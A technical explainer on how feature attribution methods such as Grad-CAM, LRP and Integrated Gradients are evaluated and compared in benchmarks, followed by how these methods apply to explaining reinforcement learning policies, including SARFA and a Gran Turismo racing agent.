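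A more practical test is whether heatmaps help people spot a model's mistakes. *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay people and 11 experts, who judged whether a classifier was right. Heatmaps were no more effective than showing the most similar training images. On dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. Automatic scores for heatmaps also correlated poorly with how well people did, so the method with the best automatic scores may not be the one that helps users most.

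### Why definitions of faithfulness disagree

Even tests that all claim to measure faithfulness can rank the same heatmaps differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that better measurement alone won't remove this. They begin with three common definitions:

- Infidelity uses the attributions to predict how much the score drops when the input changes, and takes the average squared error of the prediction. Lower is better.
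- Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked features and measures how much of the score is lost. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the top-ranked features and measures how much of the score is lost. Higher is better.

Deletion amounts to measuring comprehensiveness for sets of every size, and insertion does the same for sufficiency.

They construct a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With the two top-ranked features as the selected set, three possible explanations get these results:

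| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one definition. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. Features 2 and 3 alone produce 7, the highest score of the three pairs. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most, to 1. All these statements about the model are true, so there is no measurement error to correct.

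Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a set of attributions can be read as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, a list of features that the output depends on, or a list of features that are enough to produce the output. The right test depends on which of these claims the user intends to rely on. Their framework covers tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains new models.

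Their main example is American credit law, which requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter listing the top two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. The letter would give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use for errors.

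Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. A model might add a penalty when at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Neither factor would then appear in the letter, although together they may be the whole reason for the refusal.

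## Why are new explanation methods compared with Grad-CAM and LRP, and what does beating them show?

A paper that introduces an attribution method usually has to show that it improves on existing methods, often including Grad-CAM, LRP or a close relative. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate this, though they are too few, and not systematically chosen, to show how common the practice is. *Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025) generates explanations for large pretrained image models. Mehri and colleagues repair the gradients of transformers with LibraGrad. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) explains convolutional networks. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to rank the parts of an image by importance. *Playing the network backward* derives new versions of LRP by treating the backward pass as a two-player game. Katakam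 (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, explains classifiers for tabular data, where Grad-CAM doesn't apply.

| Paper | Older methods in the comparison | Where the new method does best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Attention Lattice Adapter* | LRP, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients | Overlap with the object, insertion and deletion, on photographs of birds |
| Mehri and colleagues | AttnLRP, Grad-CAM+, HiResCAM, gradient × input, random order | Covering up patches, averaged over seven vision transformers |
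| *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* | Score-CAM and other relatives of Grad-CAM | Deletion, insertion and the pointing game |
| *Learn to Rank* | Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and six others | Deletion |
| *Playing the network backward* | LRP and transformer-specific methods | Localisation on a vision transformer |
| Katakam | Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME | Ignoring irrelevant features in artificial data |

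To know what a new method has beaten, a reader needs the layer used for Grad-CAM, the propagation rules for LRP, and the reference input for methods that use one. *Playing the network backward* names its LRP rules. For Integrated Gradients, Katakam gives the reference input (the average of the training data) and the number of steps (50). A control that uses no information about the network is also useful, because it shows how much of a score is possible without that information. Mehri and colleagues included a random order as such a control, but Katakam's results tables contain only the five real methods.

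### Why these two methods

Grad-CAM is fast. In *Learn to Rank*, a Grad-CAM heatmap took 0.010 seconds, Integrated Gradients 0.157 seconds, and the slowest method 1.803 seconds. LRP is also fast once set up. Neither method requires retraining, so researchers can download a trained network and explain it unchanged. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues did this for all three of their ImageNet networks in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR.

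Public libraries reduce the work further. Captum covers many gradient methods, Zennit covers LRP, and pytorch-grad-cam covers Grad-CAM and its relatives. Katakam defined gradient × input to match Captum's version. Klein, Lüth and colleagues adapted existing image code when they extended their benchmark to three-dimensional data in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). Shared code makes results easier to compare, but papers that use it can also share its errors, such as the bug that Lee and colleagues found in Captum's DeepLIFT.

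Researchers also choose these baselines partly out of habit. Kowsar and colleagues write that Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients dominate the medical imaging literature, while more advanced methods remain unevaluated. Katakam writes that people typically choose attribution methods "by convention rather than measured fidelity". Reviewers probably expect the familiar methods too, though direct evidence of that is hard to find.

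Once a few papers have used the same baselines, researchers have a reason to reuse them. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) repeats the tests of earlier papers "to ensure comparability", since no single measure is generally accepted, and describes 12 baselines, starting with Grad-CAM. But reusing a test also means reusing its design choices. The 2023 paper removes pixels by setting them to zero, and replacing them with other values might have changed how the methods ranked.

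The last reason is that Grad-CAM and LRP work very differently, so beating both should mean more than beating two versions of Integrated Gradients. But how much variety LRP adds depends on which rule it uses. For a ReLU network, LRP with the epsilon rule in every layer is practically the same method as gradient × input, so a table with both has practically the same baseline twice.

### How an untuned baseline loses

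Researchers who propose a new method know its settings well and have a strong incentive to tune them, but they may run the baselines with the library's default settings. The gap in results then reflects both the quality of the methods and the effort spent tuning them.

Grad-CAM's most important setting is the layer. Researchers usually choose the last convolutional layer of a convolutional network, but a vision transformer has no such layer, and some choices give a blank map. Published results on transformers disagree about whether Grad-CAM beats Integrated Gradients, so a ranking from one paper may not hold in another. Kowsar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored higher on insertion, with 0.525 against 0.404 on the transformer ViT-Base. *Learn to Rank*, where most of the other baselines were designed for vision transformers, found that it scored lower, with 0.529 against 0.554. Grad-CAM's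 own score is almost the same in both papers, so most of the reversal comes from the much higher score for Integrated Gradients in the second. Different networks, images or settings could explain that change.

With LRP, the propagation rules matter most. On CLEVR-XAI, the version that used the z-plus rule in the hidden layers came first, while the version that used the epsilon rule throughout did very badly. Transformers also require choices about how to pass relevance through attention. In *Playing the network backward*, the new method's localisation score was 0.711 when relevance passed through the attention block in the recommended way, and 0.624 when the block used ordinary gradients. A baseline can lose the same 0.087 through one implementation choice without anyone noticing.

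The 0.711 comes from a configuration that the paper calls "localization-selected", meaning it was chosen using localisation results. The paper's method adds five adjustable features to the usual LRP parameters, including a temperature that concentrates relevance on the main path. A method with more settings has more chances to do well on a benchmark, so choosing the best result for each method still favours it over a baseline with only one or two.

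The heatmap's resolution can also decide the result of a deletion test. A Grad-CAM cell on VGG-16 covers 256 pixels. Suppose the network relies on only 20 of them, which show a bird's eye. A pixel-level heatmap can rank those 20 first, so deletion removes the evidence after 20 pixels. Grad-CAM can highlight the right cell and still need up to 256 removals, because it can't distinguish the eye from the feathers around it. The finer detail is a real advantage, but the better score doesn't show that Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong region. To check whether resolution explains the difference, one could average the pixel-level heatmap over the same cells and run deletion again.

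*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* acknowledges this effect of resolution, noting that Grad-CAM and its relatives interpolate a coarse grid. On the bird photographs in the CUB dataset, the paper's new method has a deletion score of 0.164, compared with 0.409 for the best baseline (lower is better). But when the paper measures how well each heatmap overlaps with the outline of the animal, Score-CAM comes first on both datasets, even though its deletion score on CUB is 0.426, about 2.6 times as high as the new method's. A smooth blob fills an outline better than a map of edges and small details does. Someone could therefore make either method look better by reporting only one of these measures.

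### A score of zero

*Attention Lattice Adapter* shows that overlap scores can be misleading for pixel-level methods. It reports mean intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the heatmap's highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. On CUB, the new method scores 0.693, Grad-CAM 0.161, Score-CAM 0.160, Guided Backpropagation 0.062, Integrated Gradients 0.038, and LRP 0.000.

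On CLEVR-XAI, LRP put 85% of its relevance on the right object, so a score of zero on birds is surprising. The threshold that turns a heatmap into a region may be the cause. Suppose a bird covers 8,000 pixels of a photograph. If the LRP heatmap has a few extremely bright pixels, perhaps only three lie above the threshold. Even if all three are on the bird, the IoU is 3/8,000, which rounds to 0.000. A lower threshold would include more of the bird. A programming error or an unsuitable LRP rule could also produce a zero, and the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

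In the same example, highlighting the entire photograph would be a useful control. It gives an IoU of 8,000/50,176, or 0.159. If the birds in the test are about this size, Grad-CAM's 0.161 and Score-CAM's 0.160 are hardly better than highlighting everything, and the other three baselines are worse. The new method's 0.693 would still show that it finds birds well. But its large margins over the baselines would be weak evidence about which method best explains the classifier, because the baselines weren't made to outline objects.

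Other processing between the raw attribution and the score, such as taking absolute values, clipping outliers or smoothing, can change a result, as squaring the relevance did on CLEVR-XAI. Researchers should either apply the same steps to every method or use the steps that suit each method best, and they should report which they did.

### Winning on one's own measure

A new method can win partly because the measure closely matches what it was designed to do. *Learn to Rank*, for example, learns an order of importance, and deletion and insertion depend only on that order. Its stronger version had a deletion score of 0.126, well ahead of 0.170 for the best older method, and was narrowly second on insertion, with 0.608 against 0.609. The fast version, which takes 0.016 seconds, scored 0.147 on deletion and 0.565 on insertion, and three older methods beat it on insertion. Getting better deletion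 scores than Integrated Gradients in a tenth of the time is still useful, but the result would be more convincing as evidence of faithfulness if it also held on a test that doesn't depend on ranking.

Katakam ran such a second test, with a less favourable outcome. His method averages information about the gradients over the training data and keeps only the directions in which the network's score varies consistently. It then filters the gradient for each new example in the same way. In artificial data with 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were irrelevant, the method gave the irrelevant features less weight than any baseline did. On the task with a linear rule, they received 6.6% of the weight, against 16.0% for SHAP and 24.5% for Integrated Gradients.

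These figures compare the attributions with the rule that generated the data, which may differ from what the network learned. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network classified 100% of the training examples and about 85% of the test examples correctly, and Katakam puts the test errors down to random noise in the labels. A network that has memorised noisy labels may well use irrelevant features to do so. A faithful attribution should then give those features some credit, and a filter that removes them could score better while describing the network less accurately.

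Katakam also ran ROAR, the test that retrains the network, on two real datasets. On one of them, census records used to predict income, the new method came last, though the areas under the accuracy curves were all between 0.3940 and 0.4005. He concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, but the methods differ more when measured by how far accuracy fell. The curves cover the removal of 0% to 50% of the features, so dividing each area by 0.5 gives the average accuracy, which is 78.8% for Integrated Gradients and 80.1% for the new method. The original network's accuracy was 81.5%, so removing the features that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points on average, roughly twice the 1.4 points for the new method.

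Neither number shows whether the features were important in absolute terms, because the table has no random ranking for comparison. Removing random features might also have caused a 1.4-point drop. In the original ROAR study, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

### LATEC

Researchers who have no method of their own to promote have less reason to favour one side. The largest such comparison is LATEC, by Klein and colleagues, with 17 methods and 20 measures. It covers images, volumes and point clouds, with three networks and three datasets for each. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness. For every measure, the benchmark pools the scores over networks and datasets and ranks the methods from 1 to 17. These are some of the results for images:

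| Method | Average faithfulness rank | Spread between measures | Insertion | Deletion | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 3.8 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 3.3 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Plain gradient | 10.7 | 3.0 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 4.0 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

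Grad-CAM ranks in the middle and LRP near the bottom, so a method that beats only these two might still be below average. The first two rows are versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients that average over many reference inputs. Expected Gradients was consistently near the top for faithfulness and robustness, but none of the 18 earlier evaluation studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed included it. Those studies also contradicted one another about Grad-CAM.

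LRP ranked first on sufficiency but between 11th and 16th on the other ten faithfulness measures. Klein and colleagues tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The faithfulness measures did so in only 22% of the combinations of network and dataset for LRP, and in 56% for Grad-CAM. A paper that reports one or two measures can therefore make LRP look excellent or poor, even if LRP's settings stay the same.

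The settings also affect the results. Klein and colleagues used the gamma and epsilon rules for convolutional networks but the z-plus rule for transformers. AttnLRP wasn't among the 17 methods, so LRP's low average partly reflects a version that researchers have since replaced. Klein and colleagues tuned every method by eye to avoid fitting the settings to the measures, but this favours heatmaps that look right to a person. They suggest that LRP did badly because it gave relevance to very few pixels and missed important ones. They add that other rules could change this but would need adjusting for each image.

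The same concentration helped LRP on three measures of complexity, which give better scores to attributions that a person can take in easily. LRP ranked first on all three, while Grad-CAM's average rank was 12. Grad-CAM's single blob looks simpler than a scatter of pixels, but the measures treat each pixel separately, regardless of whether the bright ones are adjacent. Klein and colleagues therefore advise caution with these results.

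Rankings of explanation methods generally carried over from one network or dataset to another, but the ranks of Grad-CAM and its relatives varied more between networks, and LRP's results differed between convolutional networks and transformers. A win over these two baselines on a single network is therefore less likely to hold on another.

### What an average rank of 4.50 means

Kowsar and colleagues tested 11 methods, without LRP, on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. The networks were ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, Grad-CAM had an insertion score of 0.630, against 0.187 for plain gradients. Its deletion score was worse, at 0.165 against 0.086. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 4.50 with a spread of 4.72. The ranks behind these numbers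 can be worked out from the scores:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 1 | 5 |
| Deletion | 11 | 4 |
| Confidence as the image comes into focus | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy as the image comes into focus | 1 | 4 |
| Infidelity | 3 | 2 |
| Stability under small changes | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 4.50 | 3.83 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 4.72 | 0.98 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the six ranks, not a margin of error, so testing more images wouldn't necessarily make it smaller. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 11 would have a standard deviation of about 3, and Grad-CAM's ranks vary even more than that. It came first on all three measures that gradually reveal the image and last or next to last on deletion and stability, so its average of 4.50 doesn't describe how it did on any of the measures. Guided Backpropagation has a lower average and a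 much smaller spread, but its heatmaps barely change when someone randomises the network's top layer, which none of the six measures checks for.

Some details of the benchmark call for caution:

- The third and fourth measures have identical values for every method in the ImageNet results, although one should measure confidence and the other correct answers. If they are really one measure, it counts twice. Counting it once would move Grad-CAM from second place to a tie for third.
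- The main text puts Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 2.67, while the supplement has 4.50. The first number makes it the best of the 11 methods and the second doesn't.
- On both transformers, Guided Backpropagation has the same scores as plain gradients on the first four measures. The likely reason is that these networks don't contain ReLUs, so the two methods are identical. Yet their infidelity scores on ViT-Base are 0.098 and 0.096. That difference must come from chance, and it is a sizeable part of the range for all 11 methods, which runs from 0.090 to 0.101.

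The infidelity results have a more basic problem, because infidelity depends on the size and sign of the attributions, and Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before computing the measures. For the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, the exact attributions for this purpose are 3 and −1, which predict every change perfectly and so have zero infidelity. Rescaling turns them into 1 and 0. If the inputs change by e₁ and e₂, the rescaled attributions predict an output change of e₁, but the real change is 3e₁ − e₂. With independent noise of variance σ² in each input, the infidelity rises from 0 to 5σ². The rescaling removes much of what infidelity is supposed to measure, which may be why the scores are so close together.

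Kowsar and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the architecture. SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. For CT scans, Grad-CAM's average rank was 7.78 on ResNet-50 and 4.00 on ViT-Base, where it was the best of any method. Most methods had more stable rankings in LATEC, but Grad-CAM's position changed with the network in both benchmarks. The exact ranks in the 2026 benchmark are less certain than this broad pattern.

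The ranking of two methods can also reverse in everyday use. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs of leaves, compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 images. When only the highlighted regions stayed visible, the classifier's confidence fell by 41.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% with Grad-CAM++. In the original Grad-CAM++ paper, the newer method had the smaller drop. *AgroVisNet* suggests that Grad-CAM did better because the network uses evidence from the whole leaf, and a broad heatmap leaves more of the leaf visible. The heatmaps also beat a random control on insertion and the drop in confidence, which the paper describes as the more informative measures for pictures that a leaf nearly fills.

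### What a fair comparison would report

In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a checklist of ten items for papers that use attributions. It is a proposal and not an agreed standard. The items fall into three groups:

- The question: the model and the exact output being explained; what counts as a feature, and any steps such as clipping or smoothing before display; and the reference input.
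- The method: what it means for a feature to be absent; the path or sampling scheme; the axioms that the method does and doesn't satisfy; and the number of steps or samples, with random seeds and a measure of uncertainty.
- The evidence: the result of at least one randomisation test; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; and the known failures that could affect this application.

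For the measures, the survey recommends Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations. The survey's example checklist, for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, fits all ten items into one paragraph, so including one wouldn't take much space in a paper.

None of the ten items on the list covers which layer is used for Grad-CAM or which rule LRP uses to pass relevance backwards, even though the survey names that rule as one of five choices that define an attribution. A paper could therefore satisfy every item and still leave out the settings that most affect its two main baselines.

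The survey also suggests steps for researchers to follow when two methods disagree. They first check that both methods explain the same output and use the same kind of feature. They then compare the methods' reference inputs and definitions of an absent feature, and measure each method's numerical error against a run with more steps or samples. The disagreement is evidence about the methods themselves only if all of these match. The same steps would suit a claim that one method beats another, since a difference in score can have the same causes.

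The examples above suggest further requirements. A paper should tune every method with a similar number of attempts, on images that the final test doesn't use. The results should include a random heatmap and an edge detector, because an edge detector can produce a convincing picture without any network. For measures of overlap, a region that covers the whole image is an easy extra control. If heatmaps differ in resolution, the paper should also score them on a common grid. It should report the result for every measure, since an average rank can hide that a method came first on one measure and last on another.

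### Why keep the old baselines

Although stronger methods exist, Grad-CAM and LRP are still useful in these tables because researchers know what to expect from them, which makes mistakes easier to detect than in a table of only new methods. So many papers have used Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 that a strange score there suggests a fault in the test. An LRP score of exactly zero is a similar warning, as are Guided Backpropagation scores identical to the plain gradient's.

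Grad-CAM and LRP also set a minimum standard for new methods. If a method takes a hundred times as long as Grad-CAM and gives no better results, few people have a reason to use it. The comparison also helps Grad-CAM's users, even if they never adopt the new method, because it can show them where Grad-CAM fails on their kind of network.

These uses require baselines with standard, published settings, so that scores from different papers can be compared. To claim that a method is the best available, a paper must compare it with well-tuned versions of the strongest competitors, which on LATEC's results for images would include DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients. A paper can report Grad-CAM and LRP both in their standard form and in the best version of each that its authors could find.

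## How is a reinforcement learning policy explained with these methods?

At each step, an agent trained by reinforcement learning receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. When a convolutional network chooses the action, Grad-CAM and LRP work on it much as they do on an image classifier. The main new difficulty is choosing the target score, because an agent's networks produce several numbers that are relevant to an action.

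### Policies and values

A policy is the function by which an agent chooses actions from observations. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy gives probabilities, from which the agent draws an action. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

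The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Since the future rewards aren't known yet, many agents learn to predict the return. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines two such predictions:

- The state value V(s) is the expected return from situation s if the agent follows its policy.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards.

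The advantage of an action is the difference Q(s, a) − V(s).

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the largest Q-value. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic, which predicts the return. The critic's predictions help train the actor, but the trained actor chooses actions without them.

Q-values for different actions are often nearly equal, because one action rarely has much effect on total future reward. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Its return is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An action that wastes one step lowers the return to 0.99 · 10 = 9.9. The agent's choice depends only on this difference of 0.1, since the other 9.9 is common to both actions.

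### Explaining the value or the choice

Suppose an agent in a game has Q(left) = 10.2 and Q(right) = 10.0, so it goes left. Feature A is the display of remaining lives, and hiding it lowers both Q-values by 5. Feature B is a coin on the left, and hiding it lowers only Q(left), by 0.3. Without A the agent still goes left, by 5.2 to 5.0. Without B it goes right, by 10.0 to 9.9. The effect of hiding a feature depends on the target score:

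| Target score | Original value | Change without A | Change without B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q(left) | 10.2 | −5 | −0.3 |
| Q(left) − Q(right) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Advantage of left over the average action | 0.1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Probability of left, from a softmax of the Q-values | 0.55 | 0 | −0.07 |

An attribution of Q(left) gives A almost 17 times the score of B, although only B decides the action. This attribution correctly shows what the expected return depends on. Explaining the choice requires a target score that cancels out whatever raises or lowers the values of all actions equally, like those in the other three rows.

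For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the attribution of Q(left) − Q(right) is the attribution of Q(left) minus that of Q(right). Subtracting two Grad-CAM maps also works, but only before the ReLU and rescaling. If a cell has the value −2 for left and −5 for right, the difference is 3, but the ReLU turns both values into 0.

The advantage in the table uses the average of the two Q-values as the state value, V(s). For an agent that always takes the best action, V(s) equals the Q-value of the chosen action, so the advantage of that action and its gradient are always zero.

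With more than two actions, the result also depends on what the chosen action is compared with. Suppose there is a third action, jumping into a pit, with a Q-value of −20. Left then has an advantage of about 10.1 over the average of all three actions, and nearly all of it is due to the pit. Its advantage over the runner-up is still only 0.2, which is due to the coin.

### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents a perturbation method designed for this problem. In one of its chess positions, the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. Stockfish's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so earlier perturbation methods highlight it.

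Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), scores each feature in five steps:

1. Remove the feature and compute the new Q-values, keeping only actions that are legal both before and after.
2. Convert the old and new Q-values to probabilities with a softmax. Call the drop in the chosen action's probability Δp.
3. Leave out the chosen action, apply a softmax to the others, and measure how much their probabilities have changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D.
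4. Compute K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative probabilities and falls towards 0 as these change.
5. Combine the two numbers in a harmonic mean: score = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

The harmonic mean of Δp and K is low if either number is low. Puri and colleagues use "specificity" for what Δp measures and "relevance" for what K measures.

Both can be seen if the agent has a third action, forward, with a Q-value of 9.0, and there is a feature C, a locked gate ahead. Hiding the gate raises Q(forward) to 12. Hiding A lowers all three Q-values by 5.

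| Hidden feature | Q(left), Q(right), Q(forward) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, lives | 5.2, 5.0, 4.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, coin | 9.9, 10.0, 9.0 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.14 |
| C, gate | 10.2, 10.0, 12.0 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

SARFA removes A completely, as intended. The relevance term lowers the gate's score from 0.51 to 0.42, but that is still three times the coin's score.

Whether the gate should score low depends on what is being explained. Puri and colleagues argue that a feature is irrelevant if removing it only improves some other action. In their example, removing a pawn would make a different bishop move stronger. But the pawn is part of the reason the engine didn't play that other move, so it belongs in an explanation of why the agent preferred its action to the alternative, though not in an explanation of what supports the chosen action.

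SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the Q-values by 10 and leave the agent's choices unchanged. But the coin's score would rise from 0.14 to 0.76, because the softmax depends on the absolute differences between Q-values.

To test the heatmaps, Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each, with or without a heatmap for the correct move:

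| Heatmap shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Change in policy and state value | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Drop in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper describes the last method as marginally better than no heatmap, but by these figures it was much worse. SARFA clearly gave the best hints. A heatmap that marks the pieces in the winning tactic helps a player whether or not the engine relied on those pieces, so a good hint doesn't necessarily show how the engine reached its move. The chess experiments also provide little evidence about trained networks, because they used Stockfish 10, which evaluates positions with hand-made rules and searches ahead.

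The SARFA paper acknowledges that the method removes pieces one at a time, so it misses combinations of pieces, and that it can't highlight an empty square, even though an open file is often the reason for a chess move. Removing things can also create situations that never occur in the game, such as Pong without a paddle.

### Past frames and future rewards

A single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so agents for Atari games usually receive the last four frames stacked as one input. The first convolutional layer sums contributions from all the frames, so Grad-CAM, which works on a later layer, gives one map for the whole stack. LRP and gradient methods go back to the input and can give each frame its own heatmap. If researchers add these heatmaps together and draw the result over the newest frame, it may highlight an empty spot where the ball was a moment earlier.

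Other agents have a recurrent memory that carries information from step to step, so an action may depend on an observation that is no longer on the screen. A heatmap of the current frame can't show that observation, but continuing the backward pass through the memory can produce a heatmap for each earlier step.

An agent may also choose an action because of rewards it expects later. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) uses a discount factor of 0.9896 for an agent that acts ten times a second, so a reward about 6.6 seconds ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. Even if a heatmap shows that braking depends on a curb, it can't show whether the agent brakes to avoid a penalty for leaving the track or to drive faster after the bend.

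Reward decomposition addresses this by learning a separate Q-value for each kind of reward. Suppose braking has an expected return of 8 from progress and −0.5 from penalties, and accelerating has 9 and −4. Braking has the higher total, 7.5 against 5, and the separate Q-values show that penalties are the reason. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) prefers this to heatmaps because the Q-values are part of the model that makes the decision. However, the agent has to learn the separate Q-values, which existing agents usually haven't done. Since the network computes each Q-value, one could also use the one for penalties as a target score and draw a heatmap for penalties alone.

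An explanation of one action doesn't describe the whole policy, so *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) combines LRP heatmaps with strategy summaries, which show the agent in a selection of informative situations.

### Grad-CAM on an actor

Like a classifier, the actor of a game-playing agent computes one score per action and then applies a softmax. Early papers differed on whether to start the gradient before or after the softmax. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) started from the probability of an action, in a study of a simulated drone that collects cubes by moving left, forward or right. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) used the action's score before the softmax, as is usual for classifiers.

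The two targets can give different heatmaps. Write hₐ for the score of action a and πₐ for its probability. The derivative of the probability with respect to any activation A is

∂πₐ/∂A = πₐ · ( ∂hₐ/∂A − Σ_b π_b · ∂h_b/∂A )

The bracket is the gradient of the action's score minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients for all actions, so anything that raises every score equally cancels out. The factor πₐ is the same for all cells, so rescaling the map removes it. With two actions, explaining the probability gives the same Grad-CAM map as explaining the difference between the two scores. Classifier explanations avoid the probability because it can rise when other classes lose support. But an agent's action depends on how the scores compare, so Luo and colleagues' choice of the probability suits the question of why the agent acted as it did.

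A stochastic policy sometimes selects an action to which it gave a low probability. The heatmap then shows what little supported that action. Luo and colleagues print the probabilities of all three actions in the corner of each heatmap so readers can see when this has happened.

Weitkamp and colleagues also replaced the final ReLU with an ELU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns a negative value z into exp(z) − 1. They cite the problem of "dying" ReLUs, but that concerns neurons that stop learning, and Grad-CAM's last step doesn't learn anything. With the ELU, the map doesn't go blank when every cell is negative. But rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 can then brighten cells with no net evidence. For example, sums of 2, 0 and −3 become 2, 0 and −0.95 after the ELU, and 1, 0.32 and 0 after rescaling, so the cell with a sum of 0 is about a third as bright as the strongest one.

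Weitkamp and colleagues note that the same formula works for the critic, but they left this for future work. In many actor-critic agents, the actor and critic share their convolutional layers, so their Grad-CAM maps are sums of the same feature maps with different weights. The critic's map would show what the expected return depends on. In the example above, it would highlight the display of lives, while the actor's map, with the probability as its target, would highlight the coin.

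### The Gran Turismo racing agent

A policy that steers a car outputs continuous values instead of choosing from a short list of actions. Vasco and colleagues, mostly at Sony AI, trained an agent to race in Gran Turismo 7. At each step, it changes the steering angle by up to 3 degrees in either direction and sets a combined throttle and brake. On three tracks, its average lap was faster than the best of more than 130,000 human players. The actor network receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and 17 numbers, such as the car's speed and recent steering. For each of the two controls, it outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution.

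Vasco and colleagues use a procedure close to Guided Grad-CAM, with the mean of the steering action as the target score. They compute a Grad-CAM map from the gradient of this mean at the fourth and last convolutional layer, which has 512 feature maps. They then multiply the map by the gradient of the mean with respect to the image's pixels, with negative values set to zero.

The feature maps are only 4 by 4 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of the image. All the detail within a cell comes from the pixel gradient. Vasco and colleagues describe this gradient as guided backpropagation, which removes negative values at every ReLU, but the steps they list remove them only at the pixels. A reader therefore can't tell which version produced the pictures.

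Positive evidence for a class score supports the class, but for a continuous action like steering, it pushes the wheel in whichever direction the game counts as positive. If that direction is right, a ReLU keeps only the evidence for steering right, even while the car turns left. The listed steps don't include reversing the sign. On a straight, the mean may be close to zero because strong evidence for steering left and right balances, and the heatmap would show only the evidence for steering right. A second map for the negative of the mean would show the evidence for steering left.

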